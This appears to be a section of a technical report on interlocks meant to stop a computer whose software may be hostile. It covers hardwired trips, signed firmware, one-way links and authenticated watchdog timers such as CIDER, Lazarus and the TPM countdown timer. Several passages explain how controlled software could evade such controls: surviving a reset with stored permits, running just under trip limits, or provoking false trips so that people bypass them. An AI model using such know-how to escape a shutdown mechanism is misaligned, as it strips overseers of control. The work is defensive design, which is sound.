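They also wrote a program that blocked attempts to replace the camera's firmware, but an attacker with full control of the operating system could remove it. Of the defences they compared, only new hardware would stop such an attacker. One of their designs uses the same switch to power the light and the part of the sensor that captures images, so no software setting can make the sensor record while the light has no power. They also considered triggering the light from the sensor's output signals, but warned that this needs care because software can often change what those signals mean, the same kind of flaw that defeated the original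 light.

Apple now says in *Don't close your MacBook, MacBook Air or MacBook Pro with a cover* that its built-in FaceTime HD camera cannot operate without its indicator light. The MacBook Neo, a 2026 model, has no separate light and shows a green indicator on the screen instead. Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light* describes a design meant to work even against software with full control of the operating system. heise's *MacBook Neo* reports that the MacBook Air and Pro still use a hardware light and that Apple has not explained why the Neo differs.

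On the MacBook Neo, an isolated part of the main chip draws the camera indicator directly on the screen, without going through the operating system. The developer Guilherme Rambo, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026), calls it "almost as secure as the hardware indicator light". "Almost" is justified because the indicator is reliable only if the isolation holds, and similar isolation in TrustZone and SGX has failed. A light that shares one power switch with the sensor doesn't depend on isolation.

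### Safety settings on industrial robots

An industrial robot is a better comparison for an interlock because a fast-moving arm can kill someone. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) describes tests of a widely used controller from the Swiss company ABB, with a robot arm in a cage. The researchers found flaws that let an attacker on the network take complete control of the controller's main computer. ABB fixed or mitigated all of the flaws before publication.

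The main computer's configuration files set the arm's speed limits and brake characteristics. The files had only weak protection against tampering, so software could change them. In one test, the researchers altered a setting that governs how precisely the arm follows its path. The arm strayed by less than two millimetres, which could still ruin some products. They also prepared settings that would have driven the joints past their physical limits, but did not run them because the robot was expensive. A technician who normally operated the robot confirmed that these settings would have been destructive.

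The operator's handheld control panel was also vulnerable, because it accepted firmware without checking who had made it. Quarta and colleagues changed the firmware so that the screen showed the robot in manual mode with its motors off when it was in automatic mode with its motors on. An operator who believed the screen might have walked up to a robot that could start moving at any moment.

The attacks in the study did not take control of the emergency stop. The stop button was wired to a separate safety board, which blocks the robot in dangerous conditions. The board is made mostly of relays and simple circuits, and users cannot reprogram it. The key switch for automatic and manual mode and the switch that an operator has to hold down to move the robot by hand were wired to the same board. An attacker who controlled the main computer could make the robot dangerous, but could not use the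 study's methods to make the stop button fail.

A working stop button helps only if someone knows when to press it and can do so in time. Quarta and colleagues point out that a false display could confuse the operator, and that the arm could move too fast for anyone to react. The wired stop protects better against a robot that is visibly out of control than against one that appears to be off.

Other robots have less of this protection. Some manufacturers implement the emergency stop in software, and some control panels with a stop button are wireless. On ABB's YuMi, a robot that works beside people without a cage, operators switch between manual and automatic mode on a screen. The researchers had no YuMi to test, but based on its software they thought an attacker could change the mode without the operator's involvement. They saw the industry gradually shifting from hardwired safety devices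 to more flexible software ones.

The robot safety standards the researchers examined did not explicitly consider an attacker. Of the 20 robotics experts who answered their survey, more than half did not think a cyberattack on a robot was realistic. The sample is too small to say much about the industry, but the researchers also found 28 robots directly accessible from the internet.

### Why engineers use programmable safety systems

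Engineers have good reasons for using programmable safety controllers despite this exposure. The most important is self-diagnosis. A relay whose contacts have welded shut looks the same as a healthy one until someone tests it or an emergency occurs. A common approximation for the chance that such a device will fail when needed is:

probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. The division by two reflects the fact that a failure happens, on average, halfway between tests, so the device is out of action for half the interval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a relay fails dangerously once in 50 years on average and staff test it once a year. The probability is then 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 1%. If a programmable controller had the same failure rate but found 90% of its failures immediately, only the other 10% would stay hidden,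 and the probability would fall to about 0.1%.

Programmable controllers can also reduce false trips. The Triconex controller can drop one faulty processor and keep running on the other two, whereas a single faulty relay in a de-energise-to-trip circuit may stop the whole plant. Relays can also be wired to vote, but this takes more wiring, and the circuit cannot easily indicate which relay has failed.

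Designers also use code in safety devices when the safety conditions are complex. A chemical reactor might need one pressure limit during start-up and another in normal operation, or it might be dangerous only at a certain combination of pressure and temperature. A few lines of code can express such a rule, while a relay circuit would need extra parts, each of which can fail. In its guidance for nuclear fuel facilities, the NRC accepts that well-designed digital technology can make control systems much more reliable and available, but requires operators to understand the new kinds of failure it brings.

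The formula for failure on demand does not account for attackers. Self-diagnosis can find broken parts, but malware can turn it off, as Triton did with one of the controller's checks. Programmable controllers may still be the safer choice overall for a plant with many complex hazards and few attackers. They are less likely to be the safer choice for an interlock meant to withstand subversion by software, especially if it only has to cut the power to a computer when a simple limit is exceeded.

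A plant can also combine programmable safety systems with physical or relay-based protections. Jeffries and colleagues recommend adding physical protections such as pressure relief valves, and note that relay-based logic carries a lower risk of cyberattack. The programmable system can then handle the complex conditions, while a separate relay or valve protects against the worst hazard even if someone has reprogrammed everything else.

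### Signed firmware

If an interlock has to run code, its makers can limit who may change that code by signing the firmware. The manufacturer attaches a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the device refuses firmware without a valid signature. Such a check on the robot's control panel would have blocked the firmware with the false display. Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers, lists some models that check signatures. For others, it recommends setting the controller's key switch to Run where possible to prevent firmware upgrades over the network.

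Brocker and Checkoway explain that the check works only if the device stores the checking code where an attacker cannot replace it and its processor can reject a new program. The processor in the MacBook camera could not reject one, so no firmware could have made the camera secure.

A signature shows who approved the code but not whether the code is safe. CISA notes that newer Triconex controllers require signed programs, but the signing certificates are on the engineers' programming workstation. An attacker who has taken over the workstation, as the attackers in Saudi Arabia may have done, could use the certificates to sign malicious programs. CISA calls the signing requirement a stopgap at best. It would be stronger if the signing key were on a separate device, and a person had to connect the device and approve each signing.

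The check also has to cover everything that affects safety. Triton entered as an ordinary control program and then changed the firmware in working memory, so a check on firmware updates alone would have missed it. Quarta and colleagues recommend also signing configuration files and customers' own programs. To keep programming convenient, they suggest that a robot could require signatures only in automatic mode and accept unsigned programs with limited privileges in manual mode.

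Even a complete signature check depends on the processor and memory it uses, and the attacks on clock settings and stored keys have already defeated such checks. Signature checks are therefore more trustworthy on a separate controller with its own memory and power supply than on the controlled system.

### One-way data links

Operators usually connect a safety controller to the plant network to get its data, not to send it commands. Dragos describes several ways to connect them. In the cheapest, the safety system shares a network with the ordinary controls. This saves wiring and lets both systems use the same sensor data, but an attacker who gets into the control network can attack the safety controllers directly.

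It is safer to put a read-only firewall between the safety controller and the rest of the network. The firewall lets data out but blocks access to the controller's programming functions. The engineer's programming workstation has to be on the protected side, so anyone who wants to change the safety program must walk over to it. Dragos considers this a minor inconvenience, since safety programs should change much less often than ordinary ones. However, the firewall is also a computer, and a flaw in it could make the programming functions reachable from outside again.

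A data diode removes that possibility by allowing data to flow only one way. In a typical design, the sending side has a light source and the receiving side has a light detector, so even malicious software on the receiving side has no way to send a signal back. The FBI recommends one-way gateways for any application that needs data from a safety system.

The US National Solar Observatory (NSO) describes telescope interlocks that follow the same principle. They report their status to the observatory's control system but take no input from it. Each local interlock controller must also keep its own equipment safe if it loses contact with the central one.

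A one-way link cannot bring the interlock information about the machine it controls, so the interlock still needs its own sensors. The link also does not stop programs that people bring in by hand, which is how Stuxnet entered Natanz. The FBI advises plants to scan any removable media before using it on the safety network. The adversary considered here cannot carry a USB stick, but a technician who copies an update from the controlled system could unknowingly carry the adversary's software across.

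### Switches that remove write access

The most reliable way to prevent reprogramming is to make it physically impossible while the interlock is in use. The manufacturer can put the program in a chip that nobody can rewrite, as Schneider Electric did with the stored copy of its firmware. If the owner needs to change the program, a switch or removable connector can interrupt the circuit that writes to the chip. The same approach would suit a server's management controller, whose firmware can otherwise provide another way to reach the power supply.

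An attacker can subvert a device that copies its program into ordinary memory and runs it from there, even if the stored original is protected. The Triton malware changed only the working copy, which was enough to control the device until its next full reset. An interlock can avoid this by running its program directly from a read-only chip. It still needs some working memory for readings and timers, so its designers must also prevent the processor from running code from that memory. An even simpler measure is to unplug the programming cable when programming is finished.

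Sergio Diaz, a product manager for a rival line of safety controllers, writes in *Security for Safety System Logic Solvers* that a key enforces physical presence. No password does this, but Diaz still argues for combining a key with a software lock, because each has its own weaknesses. The combination makes sense if both must permit a change, since the lock can then protect a controller whose key someone has left in Program. Letting the software lock override the key would be a mistake.

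The main weakness of any such switch is that someone may carelessly leave it in the programming position. This happened at the Saudi plant, so even a key that broke the write circuit would not have helped. A designer can wire the same switch to the machine's power, so that the machine cannot run while the interlock can be reprogrammed. Many chemical plants could not shut down for every small adjustment, but shutdowns are less of a problem for a computer, and an interlock that enforces a fixed power or temperature limit should seldom need reprogramming.

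## Hardwired and mechanical trips

A trip made only of contacts, coils, springs and valves has no program to change. Software in the controlled system can still affect the conditions the trip responds to, and sometimes the trip's surroundings or the people who maintain it.

### How a hardwired trip works

Suppose a machine must stop if it gets hotter than 80 degrees. An engineer fixes a strip made of two metals to the machine's casing. The metals expand at different rates, so the strip bends as it warms, and at 80 degrees it pulls two electrical contacts apart. The strip's materials and shape, not a stored number, set the limit.

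The contacts are part of a loop of wire that carries a small current from a separate low-voltage supply through the coil of a relay. While the current flows, the coil acts as a magnet and holds the relay's own contacts closed against a spring. Those contacts feed the coil of a contactor, and the machine's main power flows through the contactor. When the machine overheats, the following happens within a fraction of a second:

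1. The strip's contacts open, and the current in the loop stops.
2. The relay's coil loses its magnetism, and the spring opens the relay's contacts.
3. The contactor's coil loses its current, and another spring opens the main contacts.
4. The machine loses power.

A cut wire or a dead supply has the same effect, so the design is de-energise to trip.

To keep the machine from restarting as soon as it cools, designers put a start button in the loop and connect a second pair of the relay's contacts across the button. Pressing the button energises the coil, and the second pair carries the current after the person lets go. A trip opens that pair, so no current flows in the loop until someone presses the button again.

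Such a circuit can still fail dangerously. Contacts can weld together after carrying a heavy current, and a damaged cable can bypass the sensor and power the coil. *Standards and options for e-stops*, in the trade magazine Control Design, gives an example circuit with two contactors and a relay that monitors them. If one contactor welds shut, the other still stops the motor and the relay detects the fault.

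Software can change the machine's temperature, but it cannot move the limit or hold the relay closed unless the controlled system powers the loop or has an output connected across the sensor. A reviewer has to check for both, and also check what is inside the parts, because many monitoring relays now on sale contain a microprocessor but fit the same rail as the older kind without one.

### Relief valves, overspeed trips and control rods

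A relief valve combines the sensor, the logic and the final element in one mechanism. A spring presses a disc onto an opening in a vessel, and the disc lifts when

pressure × area of the opening > force of the spring

At 10 bar, the contents of a vessel push on a relief valve's opening of 5 square centimetres with a force of 500 newtons, so a valve held shut by a spring set to 500 newtons opens at that pressure. Software may be able to raise the pressure, but it cannot hold the valve shut. It may also be able to produce more flow than the valve can release. Engineers often size relief valves for one failure at a time because two unrelated failures rarely coincide, but software that controls the whole plant can cause several at once.

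Mechanical overspeed trips work in a similar way. IEC (2016), the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, known as IEC 60204-1, gives a centrifugal switch as an example of overspeed protection for motors. The traditional version on a steam turbine is a bolt in the shaft with a spring that holds it in. The force needed to keep the bolt in place is

F = m · r · ω²

where m is the bolt's mass, r its distance from the centre and ω the speed of rotation. A turbine running 10% too fast needs 21% more force, because 1.1² is 1.21. If the spring cannot supply it, the bolt moves outwards and strikes a lever, which shuts off the steam. Software can still run the turbine just below the limit, or at a lower speed that makes it vibrate badly.

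In many nuclear reactors, electromagnetic latches hold the control rods above the core. The rods absorb neutrons, so the chain reaction stops when they drop in. To trip the reactor, circuit breakers cut the current to the latches, and gravity pulls the rods into the core in a few seconds. No program can hold up a rod whose latch has lost its current. In some plants, however, a digital protection system controls when the breakers open, so only the last step is hardwired. The fuel also keeps producing heat after the rods have dropped, and software may control the pumps that remove that heat.

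### Hardware cut-offs in computers

Many processors have a thermal trip. If the silicon approaches a temperature that would damage it, the processor sends a signal on a dedicated wire, and circuits on the motherboard cut its power. Ordinary software cannot normally switch this off, but it controls how much heat the processor produces and often controls the fans, so it can cause or avoid a trip. On some boards, the circuit that acts on the signal is a programmable chip, and a management controller may be able to switch the machine back on after a trip. The trip responds only to heat, so it does not stop a processor from doing harmful work at a safe temperature.

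Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect* describes a cut-off that disables the built-in microphone when the lid is closed, on all Apple laptops with Apple's own processors and many of the last Intel models. A sensor detects the closed lid, for example from a magnetic field or the hinge angle, and sends a signal to simple logic that nobody can reprogram. This logic cuts either the microphone's data lines or an input that the microphone needs to work. The design is meant to prevent both software with full control of the operating system and the firmware of other chips from using the microphone while the lid is closed.

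The designers also dealt with calibration, which was probably the weak point of the pressure controllers at Natanz. If a lid sensor needs calibration, the factory sets the values and locks them permanently. The lid signal acts directly on the microphone, with no software setting in between, unlike the light on early MacBook cameras. Software can still use the microphone while the lid is open and for up to half a second after it closes, because the logic may wait that long to confirm that the lid is closed. The camera has no such disconnect because the closed lid covers it.

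### What the standards require

A person, rather than a sensor, triggers an emergency stop. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), known as ISO 13850, requires that a single human action start the stop, and that the stop be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. No start command may take effect until someone resets the stop by hand, and the reset alone must not start the machine. A stop button that only sends a request to the machine's own software could not meet these requirements if that software were hostile. The standard allows an emergency stop only as an addition to other safeguards.

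IEC 60204-1 requires stop functions to override the related start functions, and it defines three categories of stop. Category 0 removes the power immediately, as pulling out a plug does. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes the power, and category 2 leaves the power on. Control Design notes that an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

Category 1 suits a heavy flywheel, which would keep spinning for a long time without powered brakes, but the machine's own drive may have to carry out the controlled halt. If the drive's software might be hostile, a separate circuit has to cut the power after a fixed delay, whatever the drive has done by then. A computer has nothing to brake, so category 0 is usually possible, though some unsaved work will be lost.

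Neither standard bans software from the stop circuit. The IEC standard covers programmable equipment, and its 2016 edition includes requirements on "safe torque off", in which a motor drive stops supplying the current that turns the motor but stays powered itself. A Mitsubishi Electric engineer writes in Control Design that his company's version is software-based, costs less than contactors and allows a faster restart. These are good reasons to use it in a factory where the main worry is a broken part. Against hostile software, a contactor outside the drive is safer unless fixed circuits alone cut the torque.

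IEC 61511 is the standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. If the ordinary control system does not meet the standard, it must be separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system. This requirement leaves room for judgement, and the two systems may still exchange data. According to the International Society of Automation's *Building a Resilient World*, the standard now also requires a security risk assessment of the safety system.

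### Sorting safeguards by whether software can defeat them

One kind of security review looks for accidents that an attacker could cause by computer alone. In *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity*, Marszal and McGlone (2019) base this review on the process hazard analysis that US law already requires of hazardous plants. That analysis lists the ways an accident could happen, with the cause, consequences and safeguards for each.

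For every accident on the list, the reviewers ask whether someone who controlled all the plant's computers could produce the cause and, if so, whether that person could also defeat every safeguard. They clear the scenario if at least one safeguard is out of the attacker's reach. As a general rule, ISA (2016) counts control loops, safety instrumented functions and operators' responses to alarms as hackable, and mechanical devices such as relief valves as not hackable. Operators' responses are hackable because an attacker can falsify the readings they rely on, as at Natanz, where the operators' screens showed normal readings throughout the attack.

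If an attacker could produce the cause of an accident and defeat all the safeguards against it, the plant can strengthen its network security or add a safeguard that has no software. Marszal, in *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack*, gives options for a pump that could burst its pipes. The plant could install pipes that withstand more pressure than the pump can produce, a relief valve, or a relay that disconnects the motor when its current is abnormal. It could also duplicate the programmable trip in analogue parts, using a transmitter, a current-sensing relay and a valve. Stronger pipes are the best option where the plant can afford them, because they don't depend on a device tripping.

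Marszal and McGlone argue that cyberattacks have caused so little physical damage because process engineers rely on safeguards that predate the computer. This is plausible, but such damage could also be rare because few attackers have tried to cause it and those who do need detailed knowledge of the plant. Marszal and McGlone work for a consultancy that advises plants on safeguards, so they have a commercial interest in the method.

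Sorting safeguards into hackable and non-hackable also hides some detail. The book lists motor overload relays as non-hackable, but many newer ones are digital and networked. An attacker may be unable to tamper with a relief valve but still able to create a flow too large for it. The method works if reviewers examine the actual device, not just its name, and the worst case that software could produce.

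Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021) assumes that a skilled and determined attacker who targets a network will get in. The US government laboratory developed the approach for critical infrastructure. In its engineering guidance, the laboratory prefers to eliminate a hazard, substitute something safer or build in an engineered control. Policies and procedures are cheaper but less effective.

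In *Giving Low-Tech, Industrial-Grade Cyber Defense Its Due*, Buntz (2018) asked a strategist at the laboratory whether hardwired vibration sensors could have at least partly stopped Stuxnet. Based on Langner's reconstruction, the sensors might have helped against the pressure attack but would have reacted too late in the speed attack.

### Strong links and weak links

US nuclear weapons have an interlock that must keep working in a plane crash or a fire. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) describes the reasoning at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs many of the weapons' safety parts. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it. Neither caused a nuclear explosion, but the accident showed that a bomb falling from a broken aircraft goes through much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose, so a sensor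 that measured only the fall could not distinguish them.

Sandia's strong link, which Sandia Lab News (2013) dates to the 1960s, is a rugged switch that keeps electrical energy away from the parts needed for a detonation until it receives a particular signal, called the unique signal. This signal indicates that a person intends to use the weapon. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares it to a route through a maze. Each step has two possible directions, and one wrong turn locks the switch in its safe state. The switch stores the correct sequence in the shape of steel teeth.

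If the sequence had 20 steps, a number invented for illustration, a random source would produce it once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about once in a million. But stray electricity in a damaged weapon is not random. A loose wire might repeat the same pulse or alternate regularly between two. The engineers therefore choose sequences that such sources are even less likely to produce than a random source would be. The equipment that carries the signal must also never hold the whole sequence, so that no fault there can release it.

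The unique signal protects against accidents. Mueller and colleagues say that the sequence is usually fixed and unclassified, so it would not stop a sender who knew it and had access to the line. Other measures deal with unauthorised use. An interlock could use a similar signal so that a short circuit is never mistaken for permission to run. To withstand hostile software as well, the signal would have to come from outside the controlled system, and the interlock would have to reject recordings of old signals.

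The weak link needs less adaptation. It is a part the weapon cannot work without, and designers make it from a material that fails permanently in conditions such as a fire. It must fail before the strong link stops blocking energy, so that the weapon becomes harmless while its interlock still works. According to Donnell, the whole design must keep the chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident, before the enabling signals arrive, to no more than one in a million.

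A thermal fuse in a coffee maker melts at a set temperature and permanently cuts the circuit, and software cannot change the alloy's melting point. If a server cabinet overheats, the server should likewise lose power well before the heat can damage the relay meant to shut it down.

### What a second channel is worth

Engineers often install two trip circuits, or channels, either of which can stop the machine. How much this helps depends on what could make both fail. Suppose each channel develops a hidden dangerous failure at a rate λ of one in a million hours, and staff test it once a year, so that T is 8,760 hours. By the approximation already given for programmable controllers, one channel fails on demand with a probability of

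λT / 2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044

or about once in 230 demands. If two channels fail independently, the probability that both have failed at time t after a test is about (λt)². Averaged over the year, this gives

(λT)² / 3 ≈ 0.000026

which is about 170 times better. Real channels share some causes of failure, such as a flood, a bad batch of relays or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. Engineers usually allow for this with a fraction β, the share of failures that disable both channels together. With β at 5%, the result is

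((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2 ≈ 0.000023 + 0.00022 ≈ 0.00024

The second channel now reduces the risk only by a factor of 18, and common causes account for about 90% of the remaining risk, so a third identical channel would barely help.

In February 1983, both trip breakers on a reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey stayed closed after an automatic trip signal. Opening either one would have dropped the control rods. The same kind of mechanism had stuck in each breaker, with no software involved, and the operators had to trip the reactor by hand.

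The 5% is an estimate of how often nature and human error produce a common cause. An adversary that knows of a common cause and can trigger it does not have to wait for it to occur by chance. Let q be the probability that the adversary can trigger one when the trip is needed, and suppose that the same cause would also disable a single channel.

| Value of q | One channel fails | Two channels fail | Benefit of the second channel |
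|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44% | 0.024% | 18 times better |
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.4 times better |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | None |

Even a 1% chance of a deliberate failure common to both channels removes most of the benefit of adding the second. Money for a second channel is therefore better spent on a different kind of trip than on a copy of the first. For example, a relay that opens on high temperature and a fuse that melts have few weaknesses in common.

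### Couplings nobody designed

Removing every shared cable, supply and sensor may not make an interlock fully independent, as an experiment from 2002 suggests. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a program that evolved electronic circuits by trial and error. It connected ten transistors in different ways through programmable switches, measured each circuit's output and kept variations of the best ones. The goal was a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave.

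Half of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio waves from computers in the laboratory, and amplified them. Nobody had planned this, but the scoring rewarded any strong signal that was steady enough during a very short measurement.

Other circuits depended on their surroundings in different ways. In earlier experiments, some worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed to ground through it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains. Layzell also simulated a typical oscillator with all the stray electrical effects he expected in the real one, but the simulated version did not work. A review of an interlock's circuit diagram could miss such couplings,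 because the diagram shows only the connections that someone thought to include.

The experiment does not show that software can open or close a relay from across a room. The program could rewire the circuit and get the result of every attempt, but an adversary outside a hardwired interlock can do neither. The signals were also only 10 to 50 millivolts, even after amplification. A typical 24-volt relay stays closed until its supply falls to roughly 2.4 volts, so a stray signal would have to be about 50 times stronger to keep it closed. It would also have to supply enough current for the coil, which a faint radio signal cannot do.

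Donnell takes a similar view of the barriers in nuclear weapons. Some energy always leaks through, so designers must decide how much leakage is acceptable. An interlock's independence is also better expressed as a margin than as a complete absence of coupling. A relay coil that needs a substantial current has a much wider margin than a sensitive electronic input on a long unshielded cable, even if both are listed as "hardwired" in the plant's documents.

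### Bypasses and untested switches

People can disable a trip that software cannot reach. They are most likely to do so after false trips, and adding a second channel makes these more frequent. If each channel trips falsely once in ten years, the two together trip falsely about once in five years.

People also learn to ignore frequent alarms. Leveson and Turner quote a therapist at one clinic whose Therac-25 reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator in Tyler who pressed the key to proceed was doing what had become routine.

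The adversary considered here has no accomplice, but a technician who puts a wire across a troublesome sensor has the same effect as one. Software has some influence over how often technicians are tempted to do this, because it controls how close the machine runs to its limits. Staff should therefore find out why a trip happened before they reset it, and someone who does not depend on the machine's output should approve any bypass. The standards partly support this. ISO requires a machine's instructions to include an inspection before anyone resets an emergency stop, and IEC generally allows a machine to start only when its safety functions are in place and working.

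Someone who looks for a bypass can see it, but they can't see that a switch has silently failed or never worked as its designers assumed. Donnell recounts that early nuclear weapons relied for safety on electromechanical switches and on assumptions about how parts would behave in an accident, such as that soldered joints would separate and break the circuit. The designers were relying on parts that nobody had built to keep a weapon safe in an accident. When engineers later tested switches, cables and circuit boards under accident conditions, the parts behaved unpredictably and could let electricity through.

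Skipping routine tests also raises the risk of failure. If nobody tests the two channels in the earlier example for ten years, the probability that both fail on demand rises from 0.024% to about 0.45%, slightly worse than a single channel tested yearly. The test has to cover the whole chain, from heating the strip to checking that the main contacts open, because a relay can click even when the contactor is welded shut. A chemical plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown to run this test, while a computer's owner can run it whenever the machine is not in use.

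## Timers that stop a machine unless permission is renewed

A hardwired trip responds to heat, speed or pressure, so it doesn't stop software that causes harm while keeping these within safe limits. A timer can partly fill this gap by stopping the machine after a set period unless someone outside renews its permission to run. It doesn't need a sensor to distinguish harmful software from harmless software. If the outside party loses its connection, the permission expires and the machine stops, much as a de-energise-to-trip relay opens when a wire breaks.

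### The ordinary watchdog

Microcontrollers, which are small single-chip computers, commonly contain a watchdog timer that counts down and resets the chip if it reaches zero. A working program keeps sending the timer a signal that restarts the count. If the program crashes or gets stuck in a loop, the signals stop, so the chip resets and the program starts again.

An ordinary watchdog timer resets the machine unless software keeps sending it a signal. The signal shows that some program is running, but not whether it is the right one. Xu, Huber and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* that sending it can be as simple as writing a fixed number to a register, so hostile software can postpone the reset indefinitely.

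The simplest remedy is a timer that software can start but cannot postpone or switch off, so the reset always happens. But the reset interrupts good software as often as bad, perhaps during a critical operation, and Xu and colleagues expect that many devices could not tolerate this.

### How an authenticated watchdog works

Their own design, CIDER, lets a trusted outsider postpone the reset. It is for small connected computers such as traffic-light and lift controllers, which an attacker might take over in large numbers. The aim is that the owner's server can make any device run software of the owner's choice within a fixed time, even if an attacker controls everything the device normally runs. It works as follows:

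1. After a reset, protected start-up code runs first. It checks that the owner's server approves the installed software, and fetches a replacement if not.
2. The start-up code locks its own storage against changes and starts the timer, giving it a time limit and the server's public key. Only another reset can undo these steps.
3. The ordinary software starts. To keep running, it asks the timer for a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and sends the nonce to the server.
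4. If the server agrees, it signs a ticket containing the nonce and a number of seconds.
5. The software passes the ticket to the timer, which checks the signature and the nonce and then postpones the reset by that many seconds.
6. If no valid ticket arrives in time, the timer resets the device and the start-up code takes over again.

The timer uses a public key, which can check a signature but not produce one, so it contains no secret to steal. The nonce prevents a used ticket from working again, whereas Stuxnet could replay its recorded pressure readings indefinitely. Every message passes through the untrusted software, but it can only withhold or corrupt a ticket, and in either case the timer keeps counting down to the reset.

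### What the prototypes showed

Xu and colleagues built CIDER on three boards. They put the timer on a separate small board, connected to the main one by only two data wires and a reset wire. The timer's chip costs less than $3 in bulk, and they estimate that a cheaper version would cost less than $1. The timer runs 200 lines of its own code and a 3,600-line cryptographic library that its developers had mathematically proved to meet its specification.

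| Board and approximate price | Normal start-up | Added delay with a stored start permit | Added delay without one | Added delay when installing new software | Slowdown with one-minute tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HummingBoard Edge, $240 | 0.98 s | 0.27 s | 5.4 s | 14.6 s | 0.28% |
| Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3, $35 | 1.25 s | 0.48 s | 7.4 s | 19.5 s | 0.32% |
| Nucleo-L476RG, $15 | 0.01 s | 4.3 s | 17.5 s | 30.2 s | 0.64% |

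The software can fetch the start permit, a second kind of ticket, in advance so that the next start-up does not have to wait for the network. With five-minute tickets, the slowdown was at most 0.16%. The researchers also ran ordinary operating systems and programs on the boards for up to a day and saw nothing abnormal.

The researchers had more trouble with the storage locks than with the timer. On the Raspberry Pi module, the storage chip's reset pin wasn't connected to the reset signal, so the lock stayed on even after a reset, until they soldered in a wire. The HummingBoard's maker had wired that pin so that software could reset the storage chip separately from the processor, which would have removed the lock while untrusted software was still running. The researchers added a second lock that opens only with a secret number.

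*The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) removes the need for a separate timer board. Its system, Lazarus, runs the timer as a program inside ARM's TrustZone, on a class of microcontroller that costs between a few cents and a few dollars. The program uses the chip's watchdog timer, which can count for only a few minutes. It can get a ten-minute limit from a one-minute watchdog by restarting it ten times and then letting it run out. Renewing permission with a ticket every minute slowed the device by 0.80%, and renewing it every hour slowed it by 0.01%.

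Because the timer shares a chip with ordinary software, that software could have frozen the countdown by putting the chip into one of the low-power modes that stop the watchdog's clock. Lazarus blocks those modes. The Wi-Fi chip was another concern because it is a small computer with its own replaceable firmware. The researchers disabled its update mode by wiring one pin to a fixed voltage.

The measurements of CIDER and Lazarus cover speed, size and compatibility. The case for their security is mainly analytical, and later researchers disputed it. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024) concludes that neither system guarantees recovery. Attackers can easily make a device unavailable by tampering with its tickets, and they could also block recovery by exploiting a weakness in the trusted firmware. Ticket tampering is mostly a nuisance for an interlock, since a device without valid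 tickets should stop. The firmware attack is more serious because a fault that blocks recovery might also block the reset.

### Industry standards

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for security hardware, has adopted the same idea. Its specification for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in many PCs and servers, includes an Authenticated Countdown Timer. According to Electronic Specifier's *TPM 2.0 specification for rising cyber security threats*, the timer restarts the computer when it reaches zero and so offers a way to regain control of a compromised machine. A single command sets the number of seconds left, and the sender needs authorisation, according to the programming reference *Class TPM2_ACT_SetTimeout_REQUEST*. The timer is no better than an ordinary watchdog if the machine's own operating system has that authorisation.

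In August 2022 the Trusted Computing Group published *Cyber Resilient Module and Building Block Requirements*, which covers watchdogs and latches, the group's name for locks that only a reset can open. A second version is in preparation. The group's *Ensuring cyber resilience from the hardware up* (2025) explains that an authority outside the device manages the watchdog's counter. Proposals for expiring licences on AI chips apply the same principle to much larger processors.

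### How long the machine can keep running

Refusing to sign another ticket does not stop a machine at once. The longest it can continue is

stopping time ≤ time left on the timer + life of any unused ticket + reset time

Suppose a machine has two-hour tickets and renews them every hour. Each ticket resets the timer to two hours, and resetting the machine takes ten seconds. At 14:00 the owner decides to stop the machine, which last renewed at 13:40. The timer runs out at 15:40, an hour and 40 minutes after the decision, and the machine stops ten seconds later. If it had renewed at exactly 14:00, it would have kept running for two hours and ten seconds.

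The middle term matters because a ticket's life starts when the timer accepts it, not when the server signs it. One signed but unused ticket could add as much as two hours. A designer can nearly eliminate this term by making each nonce expire after, say, 30 seconds, so that the timer rejects late tickets.

CIDER's start permit can add much more time. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that compromised software with a stored permit can survive one more reset, even if the server has since detected the compromise. The software would then run until the timer expired again, and their example of an initial timer setting is one day. They suggest a shorter setting to compensate. An interlock would do better without stored permits, since its owner can accept a slower start.

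Shorter tickets stop a hostile machine sooner but make a well-behaved one more dependent on the network. In the table below, each machine renews halfway through its ticket's life, and the network then fails for 90 minutes. Huber and colleagues measured the slowdowns shown, at the same renewal intervals.

| Ticket life | Renewal interval | Slowdown | Longest run after a refusal, before the reset | Machines stopped by the 90-minute failure |
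|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.16% | 10 minutes | All |
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 0.01% | 2 hours | About half |
| 48 hours | 24 hours | 0.001% | 48 hours | None |

When the network fails, machines with two-hour tickets have between one and two hours left on their timers, so about half of them stop. The computing required is negligible in every row, so the main drawback of short tickets is lost work whenever the network or the server fails. An attacker can also cause such failures. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* reports that, under a network attack, devices running Lazarus were available only 1.66% of the time.

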